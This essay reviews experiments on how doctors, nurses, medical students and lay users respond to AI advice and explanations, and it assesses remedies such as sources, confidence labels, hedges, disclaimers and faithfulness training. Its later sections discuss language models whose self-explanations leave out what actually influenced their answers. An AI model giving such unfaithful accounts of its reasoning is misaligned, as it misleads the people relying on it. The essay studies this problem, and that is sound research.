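Time pressure gives experts less opportunity to check an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. They had a time limit for half of the images. The AI gave only a number, so the experiment measured the influence of an answer without an explanation.

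About 7% of the time, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate after seeing an inaccurate one from the AI. The time limit made these errors larger but not more common. Some of them may have been ordinary variation, since a person who estimates the same image twice will not always give the same figure.

A standard measure shows how far a person moves towards advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

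If a pathologist's first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 60% and the pathologist's final estimate is 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and that it had more influence under time pressure. Giving the two equal weight can be sensible if the AI is about as good as the expert, but it does harm when the AI is far off. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

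Doctors working outside their own field have less knowledge with which to check an AI's advice, but they also have more to gain from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 117 emergency and internal medicine physicians and 106 radiologists read X-rays. Annotations on the images made the non-radiologists more accurate but did not clearly benefit the radiologists. The title of Gaube and colleagues' paper attributes the benefit to "correct" advice, so the result does not show how well non-radiologists would cope with wrong advice.

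In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI's help, either without explanations or with one of three kinds. When the AI was wrong, correct explanations misled participants into agreeing with it. When the AI was right, explanations with many errors made participants less accurate. Participants therefore paid attention to whether the explanations were true, but a true statement about an X-ray can accompany a wrong diagnosis.

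A doctor who sees the AI's answer first has no independent diagnosis to check it against. Xu and colleagues report that when the AI got a skin image wrong, both the public and primary care physicians did worse if they had seen its answer first. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which suggestions improved general practitioners' accuracy when they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Doctors are more open to a suggestion before they have formed a hypothesis, so an early one influences them more, whether it is right or wrong.

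### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch bad AI advice. A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* suggested that they do this less well than hoped, Michigan Engineering reported. Jabbour said a clinician must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. That can be difficult with the visual annotations used in early studies, so written reasons might work better.

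Spitzer and colleagues tested written explanations with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing each diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a standard reply with a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

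| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (points) | Right first diagnoses followed | Wrong first diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reply | 75% | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect separate figures for cases with right and wrong explanations. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

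Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's errors. The table supports this in comparison with lists, but not with the standard reply, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with step-by-step explanations and standard replies. The main difference was that radiologists given step-by-step explanations accepted right diagnoses more often. They also followed a right diagnosis slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning closely, faulty reasoning should have put some of them off. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the steps.

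The standard reply was not quite a bare answer either. It averaged 63 words, though these often just restated the case.

GPT-4's accuracy also differed between the formats. Each case counted for 5 points of a radiologist's score, so a single case that GPT-4 got right only in its step-by-step version could account for much of that format's 7.2-point lead over the standard reply. To remove this difference, the researchers looked only at cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant advantage. The radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with standard replies and 77.6% without AI.

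These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, which is too few to show that the formats work equally well. In a separate analysis of all 20 cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step explanations still did better than both alternatives. The evidence that they helped is reasonable, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

It is harder to explain why radiologists so often followed the first suggestion in a list when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other diagnoses. That could explain why a radiologist would stay within the list, but not why they would choose its first entry. In three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the second was right. The wrong diagnoses also came from partly different cases in each format, and some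 may have been more tempting than others.

Radiologists who rejected a wrong suggestion did not necessarily give the right diagnosis instead. The advantage of step-by-step explanations over lists also held when radiologists diagnosed cases from their own subspecialty.

### Medical students and explanations of wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible treatments, usually medicines, according to how likely each was to be right. They did this before and after seeing a recommendation from GPT-4o, which some students saw with an explanation. More accurate estimates earned the students more money and also raised money for patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

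"Accuracy" in this study is the average probability that students assigned to the right treatment, not the share of cases in which they would have prescribed correctly.

| GPT-4o's recommendation | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, so explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points across the 3,855 decisions. By the same figures, explanations would lower accuracy only if GPT-4o were right less than about 44% of the time.

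An undated draft of the same study, *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues), shows that GPT-4o's wrong recommendations did about three times as much harm on their own as the explanations added. Students who had started with the right treatment gave it a probability of 79.9% before GPT-4o recommended a wrong one. Afterwards, they gave it 35.7% if they saw only the recommendation and 21.3% if they also saw an explanation.

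The figures to use are the gain of 6.3 points and the loss of 4.9, which appear in both the later version and the draft's own table. The draft's abstract gives a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6. These are probably left over from earlier work, since the draft also has duplicate sections, a heading marked "OLD" and missing table numbers. The draft's text also gives 6.0 and 4.4, which come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between students.

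Khanna and colleagues grouped students by how accurate and how confident they were before seeing GPT-4o's advice. Students who were competent but uncertain lost the most when GPT-4o was wrong. The last column combines the two effects at 73% accuracy.

| Students before seeing the advice | Effect of explanation, AI right | Effect of explanation, AI wrong | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
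| More accurate, less confident | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less accurate, more confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, less confident | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The less accurate students could not have lost 12.4 points, because when GPT-4o was wrong they gave the right treatment only about 9 to 11% of the time even without an explanation. The test of whether explanations of wrong advice hurt the more accurate students more was also not statistically significant. It is plausible that a good student who doubts their own judgement would give in to a fluent argument, and the pattern is a reason for further research, but it is too uncertain to guide decisions about individual students.

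Telling students how uncertain GPT-4o was did not prevent the harm. Some students saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the others. Khanna and colleagues take this to mean that probabilities make the problem worse. However, students who saw probabilities with an explanation were more accurate on wrong advice than those who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (11.6% against 7.3%). The probabilities had raised their accuracy, so it had further to fall when explanations were added.

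In a smaller trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, also found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, but correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. As in the fencing experiment, beginners may know too little to use a correct explanation, but a trial of this size could also have missed a gain of 6 points. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, discuss a simulated experiment of this kind alongside a study in which medical students reported on their own supervised use of AI. A student's report that AI helped is not enough to show that it did, since students may not notice the explanations that misled them.

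### The case for showing explanations selectively

Khanna and colleagues argue that AI systems should give explanations only when the explanations are likely to help, and they criticise rules that require them for all high-risk AI. They reason that a language model's explanations are equally persuasive whether its answer is right or wrong, but that readers treat a persuasive explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

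Their model of this effect is easiest to follow in terms of odds. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four options, it recommends any particular wrong option 6.75% of the time. A student's odds that the recommended treatment is right should then change as follows, with *k* as the extra weight they give to a persuasive explanation:

Odds after = odds before × (0.73 ÷ 0.0675) × *k*

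Suppose a student initially thinks the treatment has a 20% chance of being right. Without extra weight (*k* = 1), the recommendation should raise this to 73%. If a persuasive explanation doubles those odds (*k* = 2), the student ends up at 84%, whether or not the treatment is right.

The students' behaviour roughly fits this account. The researchers used how far students changed their estimates to calculate how accurate they seemed to think GPT-4o was. Explanations raised this figure from 83.9% to 88.2% when GPT-4o was right and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. The increases were similar, but students still gave right advice more weight than wrong advice. The formula also leaves out any useful evidence in the explanation itself, so a student who learns something relevant from it has good reason to change their estimate more than the formula allows.

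The researchers compared explaining every recommendation with two selective policies. One shows explanations only when the AI's confidence is above 85%, and the other shows them only to less competent users. They estimated that the selective policies would be worth more, but they appear to have counted the gain among the cases or users that receive explanations as if it applied to all cases or users.

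| Who or what receives explanations | Share of decisions | Published gain (points) | Gain averaged over all decisions | Published annual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 3.3 | 3.3 | $1.82 billion |
| Cases with AI confidence above 85% | 52% | 4.4 | about 2.3 | $2.42 billion |
| Less competent users | 50% | 4.7 | about 2.4 | $2.59 billion |

After this correction, explaining every recommendation gives the largest average gain. The 4.7-point figure also suggests the same mistake, because showing explanations only when the AI is right would gain 4.6 points (73% of 6.3), and no realistic policy of withholding them should exceed that.

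The dollar values contain a separate error. Khanna and colleagues assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. An improvement of 3.3 percentage points would then prevent 16.5 million errors, worth $181.5 billion, a hundred times the published value. The larger number is no more credible, because the calculation counts a change in the probability that students assign to a treatment as a change in the number of errors. It also assumes that practising doctors would respond as these students did and that all errors cost the same.

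It is easier to defend withholding explanations only where they do more harm than good. On average, they did net harm only to the more accurate, less confident students. If these students made up a quarter of users, withholding explanations from them would raise overall accuracy by about 0.2 points. The benefit could be larger where following wrong advice is much more dangerous than missing right advice. At GPT-4o's accuracy, explanations added 4.6 points to overall accuracy through right advice and took away 1.3 through wrong advice. They would therefore do net harm if each point lost mattered more than about 3.5 times as much as each point gained.

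A rule that depends on the AI's confidence works only if high confidence means an answer is more likely to be right. In the later version of the study, GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of high-confidence cases, barely above its overall accuracy of 73.4%. The rule would withhold explanations in nearly half of the cases, yet the remaining answers would be only slightly more accurate. In the draft by Khanna and colleagues, accuracy in high-confidence cases was 91%, which would make such a rule far more useful.

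### Nurses who doubted wrong advice but accepted it

Clinicians can doubt an answer without rejecting it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians online for a pilot study. Each participant read 21 short invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. For each case, participants chose whether to accept the recommendation, rated how much they trusted it, and then learned whether it was right.

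They trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the right ones (112 of 680). About 40% of the recommendations they accepted were wrong. The acceptance rates may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

The study did not compare recommendations with and without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations contributed to these decisions. Participants stated their own professions, and nobody checked their credentials. The task also did not reflect nurses' usual work, which includes assessing and monitoring patients and deciding when to call a doctor. In practice, a nurse who doubted a recommendation could call a doctor, but nurses in the study could only accept or reject it.

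### Why the findings differ

The studies of radiologists and medical students found more similar results than their conclusions suggest. In both, participants who saw explanations accepted correct advice more often. When the advice was wrong, radiologists given step-by-step explanations followed it about as often as those given standard replies, but explanations made the students less accurate.

The tasks may account for part of this difference. The radiologists had to think of a diagnosis and type it, whereas the students chose from five options that included GPT-4o's recommendation, and the nurses did not have to produce a diagnosis. Accepting a suggestion is easier than coming up with an alternative, so studies that offer ready-made options may overstate how often clinicians would follow wrong advice when they have to write their own conclusion. However, the students recorded their own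 estimates before seeing the AI's advice and explanations still misled them, so forming an opinion first is not enough if the person holds it weakly.

Format also matters, but probably no single rule describes how. Radiologists often followed the first suggestion in a list when it was wrong. Some students saw explanations that covered two treatments. When GPT-4o was wrong, their accuracy fell more than that of students who saw only one treatment, but they still ended up more accurate. The effect may depend on both the number of options and whether the text gives readers a reason to choose between them.

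Seniority probably helps, though the evidence is indirect. The pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI, and students judging skin images were somewhat more likely to defer than doctors were. But the radiologists differed from the medical students in country, task and AI model as well as in experience. Less experienced radiologists also seemed to benefit from step-by-step explanations much as their senior colleagues did.

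It may also matter whether a model is explaining its own answer, because its working can expose its mistake. GPT-4 explained its own diagnoses to the radiologists, whereas GPT-4V justified another system's diagnoses in the skin study. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate this effect.

### From wrong answers to patient harm

All of these experiments used written cases or images instead of patients in a clinic. They can show how often clinicians accept a wrong answer, but harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong in practice and whether anyone catches the mistake:

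Uncaught wrong answers = share of AI answers that are wrong × share of those that clinicians accept × share that nobody catches later

For example, suppose an AI is wrong for 10% of patients, clinicians accept 30% of its wrong answers, and later tests or colleagues catch 80% of those. Six patients in every 1,000 would then have an uncaught wrong diagnosis. Without the later checks, 30 would. The experiments mainly measure how often clinicians accept wrong answers, which is the 30% in this example. Researchers often choose the AI's error rate themselves, as in the nurse study, where more than half of the recommendations were wrong.

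Even a count of uncaught errors would not show how much harm the AI caused. Some of those patients would have been misdiagnosed without it, and other patients avoided a misdiagnosis because the AI corrected their doctor. The consequences also vary, from a misnamed harmless cyst that may change nothing to a missed brain bleed that can kill. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the harm wrong decisions might cause.

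Short experiments also miss changes that take years. Some trainees interviewed by Dreher and colleagues worried that relying on AI could weaken their clinical skills. A doctor who no longer makes diagnoses unaided may gradually lose the ability to form an independent opinion to check an AI's explanation against.

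## Remedies that change what the system says

Developers can add sources, a confidence rating, a warning or a button for checking the answer to a chatbot's replies, or train the model to explain its answers more accurately. They can make these changes even though they can't give every user a doctor's training. Such a remedy should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, so a good test includes both.

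### Sources and visible contradictions

A link to a source lets readers compare an answer with something the model did not write. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of links with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right on half of them. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta gave its answer either alone or with an explanation, three links, or both. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

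| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When a reply had both an explanation and sources, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it had neither. People often accepted wrong answers with every type of reply because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

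Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. Even so, people who opened a source still answered wrongly nearly two thirds of the time. They also took longer, spending about 2.1 minutes per question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they did not.

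The links in this experiment were probably better than the links users often get. Kim and colleagues found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, but some of the 16 participants in a preliminary study received broken or irrelevant links from ChatGPT. Links can also reassure people who never open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

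Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions affected only three questions, so differences between questions may account for part of the gap. A tool that highlighted contradictions could still help readers who would otherwise miss them, but it would not help with the other nine explanations.

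Follow-up prompts were a poor substitute for a source. In the preliminary study, participants repeated their tasks with these prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 3 of 47 cases and otherwise kept the same answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

More detailed sourcing may increase doubt without changing what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits a chatbot's answer and its source papers into separate claims. It marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with one that gave ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with the detailed interface but changed its text about as much.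 They liked the idea, but the extra information cluttered the screen and they had little time. The study measured how much text people changed, so it could not show whether they corrected the most important errors. Still, the result resembles the finding that nurses trusted wrong recommendations less but accepted half of them anyway.

### Buttons for checking an answer

A verification tool looks up the evidence for the user. McVerry describes how Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested one with 477 people who thought they were trying a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before they could continue, some could choose whether to click one, and some had no way to check.

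The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, which would make an optional button look more effective than it is. Requiring everyone to click avoids this problem but takes up every user's time, including those who received a correct answer.

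The assistant gave only false information, so the experiment could not show whether the tool would also make people doubt true answers. It measured how credible people found the assistant and its claims, not what treatment they would choose. A button is also only as reliable as the check it runs. If it only had the same model check its own answer, users would repeat the mistake of the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT to confirm its invented court cases.

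### Confidence labels and percentages

A confidence label is quicker to read than a source and could show people which answers to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2025 with eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about such labels. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "85% confident" would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so users wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

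The researchers also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Some 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 14 said they always did and 39 said they never did. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice.

In the experiment that followed, each of 5,151 adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot reply. The reply explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem, or gave the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some replies were wrong; the wrong labetalol reply gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. Depending on the group, the screenshot showed a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree", or no indicator.

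On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of replies marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The gap between correct and incorrect replies was similar (3.78 against 3.63). Even replies marked low-confidence scored well above the middle of the scale. Most of the people interviewed had preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but replies with percentages received the lowest trust ratings in the experiment. Replies with source icons were rated slightly higher, although participants saw only screenshots and could not open the sources.

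The indicators stopped affecting trust once participants learned whether the reply was right. This is unsurprising, because a forecast of whether an answer is right is of little use to someone who already knows. People at home rarely find out, and Jones and colleagues found that students who received no feedback did not adjust how much they relied on an assistant. The small effects seen before participants learned the result are therefore more relevant to ordinary use.

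These effects may underestimate what a good indicator could do. Each person saw only one reply and could not compare a high rating with a low one. The researchers also attached high and low ratings to both right and wrong replies, so the ratings could not help anyone tell which replies were right. When Cohen and colleagues showed probabilities for each option, the results were better on visual puzzles than on logic questions.

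Displaying confidence also carries a risk for the company. Trust fell further when a reply marked as high-confidence turned out to be wrong, and one interviewee said they would probably stop using AI after such an error. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious ratings may be better. But if many right answers carry a low rating, users will check them needlessly or learn to ignore the rating.

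### Hedged wording

Hedges such as "I'm not sure" put the uncertainty in the reply, where readers are less likely to overlook it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on a model's answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Wording can therefore greatly change how much people rely on an answer, but hedges protect them only if they appear on the wrong answers or lead people to check.

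In an early test of hedging, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and most also had help from an AI search engine that answered half of the questions correctly. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. The researchers chose these answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

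| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge clearly improved accuracy, mainly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Although the hedges were placed at random, they may have helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. But their accuracy was almost the same on both (75.7% and 73.6%), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with all answers.

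Hedging also had a drawback for the provider, because people who saw the first-person hedge were less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges). They were also no more accurate than people without AI, though a system that was right more than half the time would have been more useful.

When people cannot look anything up, a hedge helps only if it is on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle task in which a person told an AI model which piece to place. Most participants could not see the AI's board and had to judge from its message whether it had picked the right piece. With the original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

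The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves. Participants now accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones. The description alone let them compare the chosen piece with the instruction, and the hedge showed them which moves to check.

The hedges were well placed because the researchers already knew which moves were wrong. A system in real use has to rely on its own uncertainty. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to place the hedges, that signal identified wrong moves only slightly better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55). Participants still responded to the hedges but did not make better decisions, and the researchers warn that such hedges can do more harm than good.

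Together, the two experiments suggest that a randomly placed hedge can help people who can check the answer, but that people who can't check it need the hedges to appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Someone deciding at home whether a mole is dangerous often can't check.

### Disclaimers and other ways to make people cautious

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three simple ways to make people more careful with AI advice. They had 400 people answer two LSAT questions and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For one group, the advice always ended with the same disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information". Another group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. A third group read advice that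 argued for an answer without stating it.

The table covers the LSAT questions and includes only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

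Highlighting, leaving the answer unstated and adding a disclaimer each made people follow wrong advice less often. The first two also seemed to make them follow right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = .04).

That result is encouraging because a disclaimer is easy to add and took people little extra time. However, it was the only significant result among 12 such comparisons, and it came from two LSAT questions. The disclaimer brought no clear improvement on the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer. Highlighting slowed people down and made them rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, perhaps because a word can be improbable without being wrong, as when a model splits the probability between two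 synonyms.

None of the changes fixed misplaced confidence. Across all the LSAT groups, people's confidence rose more when they had been wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they had been right.

### Why people can accept fewer wrong answers without judging better

A general warning to doubt every answer does not help people identify the wrong ones, so they may accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. To improve people's judgement, a remedy has to give them information that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, or lead them to find it. An example is a source that contradicts a wrong answer.

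Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time, and a warning makes a user 10 percentage points less likely to accept any of its answers. For every 100 questions, the user rejects 2 more of the AI's 20 wrong answers and 8 more of its 80 right ones. Overreliance falls, but the user gets 6 more questions wrong. Because this AI gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones, a warning would help only if it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more than four times as much as acceptance of right ones. In the LSAT experiment, highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 18 points and of right answers by 14. If those figures held for yes-or-no questions, highlighting would improve accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 56% of the time. With five options the limit is lower, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong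 one.

The experiments on sources, hedges and disclaimers mostly used an AI that was right half the time, which makes caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system. But a warning about a medicine dose may still be worthwhile if it prevents one overdose, even if it leads people to call a pharmacist about many correct answers.

### Arguments instead of verdicts

Another proposal is for systems to present explanations as arguments to weigh, not as the reasons for a finished answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that people should treat self-explanations this way rather than as faithful accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. A medical system could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, or several models could argue for different views. The user would then have no single verdict to defer to, and a doctor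 could use a good point about a patient's swollen ankles even if it had played no part in the model's calculation.

The same paper gives the main objection, that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be both faithful and useful, and do not accept usefulness as a substitute for faithfulness. How far the two positions conflict depends on whether a person acts on a claim about the case or a claim about how the system reached its answer. A doctor who examines the ankles is acting on a claim about the patient and can check it. But if a bank's system refuses someone a loan and gives low income as the reason, that person may spend a year trying to earn more. If the system had really responded to their postcode, the effort would be wasted, even if the stated reason sounded sensible.

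Faithfulness can matter to the doctor too. After a model has arrived at a diagnosis of heart failure, it may list only the facts that support it. A doctor who takes the list as a fair summary of the evidence will think the diagnosis is better supported than it is. Asking for arguments for and against the diagnosis reduces this risk, though the model still determines what is included.

Lay readers face a further difficulty, because weighing medical arguments takes medical knowledge. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers less often, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Removing the verdict can also make advice harder to use. In the jar task, people who received the argument without the final estimate had to do the last calculation themselves. They spent much longer on the advice and moved their estimates towards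 good advice only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for people who received the full advice. The argument still favoured one answer, so the experiment did not test the balanced debate that Herrewijnen and colleagues have in mind.

### Training models to explain themselves better

Training could make explanations more accurate, whereas sources and warnings help users cope with misleading ones. Making models larger may not be enough. In Mayne and colleagues' study of 18 models, explanations from larger Qwen models were better guides to the models' behaviour than those from smaller ones, but proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. Longer reasoning brought only limited gains.

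*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 training method by Eikema and colleagues that improved the calibration of models' hedges. Better hedges would help users who see the same confident tone on every answer. But the puzzle experiment showed that even well-calibrated hedges help little if a model is nearly as uncertain about its right answers as its wrong ones.

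Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to report what had influenced their answers. For example, they ask a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers "to be helpful". They then add the word "secretly" to the question, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model now answers "to take credit", the added word has changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. During training, the researchers rewarded the model each time its explanation followed this rule.

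The researchers measured success as the correlation between whether the added text changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always or never mentions the text scores 0, and one that mentions it exactly when it changed the answer scores 1. A model would score 0.5 if it mentioned the text in 75 of 100 cases where the text changed the answer and in 25 of 100 where it did not.

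Before training, the two models scored close to 0. Afterwards, Llama 3.1-8B scored 0.54 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.40 on added words. The paper reports higher scores, 0.66 and 0.61, when the added text was an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", but it gives the same two scores for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake. That method taught the models to predict whether the added text had changed their answer. They learned to do so but still didn't mention the text's effect in their explanations, so a model can leave out usable information it has about itself.

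The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but much less to new kinds of influence. Llama scored only 0.18 on opinions after training on added words, and the other combinations transferred even less. This is a serious limitation because a chatbot's answer can depend on many things that nobody thought to include in training. Part of the measured gain may also be misleading, because the researchers recorded which words changed the models' answers before they trained the models, and training may have shifted the models' decisions to fit those records.

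Both models are small by current standards, and Cheah and colleagues did not test the explanations on human readers. Training also made the explanations shorter, which might make them easier to check or might remove context that a reader needs.

If the method worked reliably in large models, it could help even people who know nothing about the subject. A student who reads that the teacher's opinion changed the chatbot's answer has good reason to doubt that answer. But many wrong answers have no such obvious cause. The parent who asked about a child's medicine already had a faithful explanation of a wrong dose. Well-calibrated confidence might have warned the parent that the dose could be wrong, but the parent would still have needed someone to find the missing conversion and work out the right dose.

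## Remedies that change when, how and to whom it is said

A system can change the effect of an explanation without rewording it by withholding it until the user has thought about the question. It can also show different versions to different people. The parent who asked about a child's medicine might have noticed the missing conversion if the chatbot had first asked for the child's weight in kilograms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates remedies that help people judge how reliable a system is, such as confidence ratings, from remedies that push people to consider the evidence for themselves, as designs that make the user think first are meant to do.

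### Interrupting quick acceptance

Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation used them long before chatbots existed, as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*).

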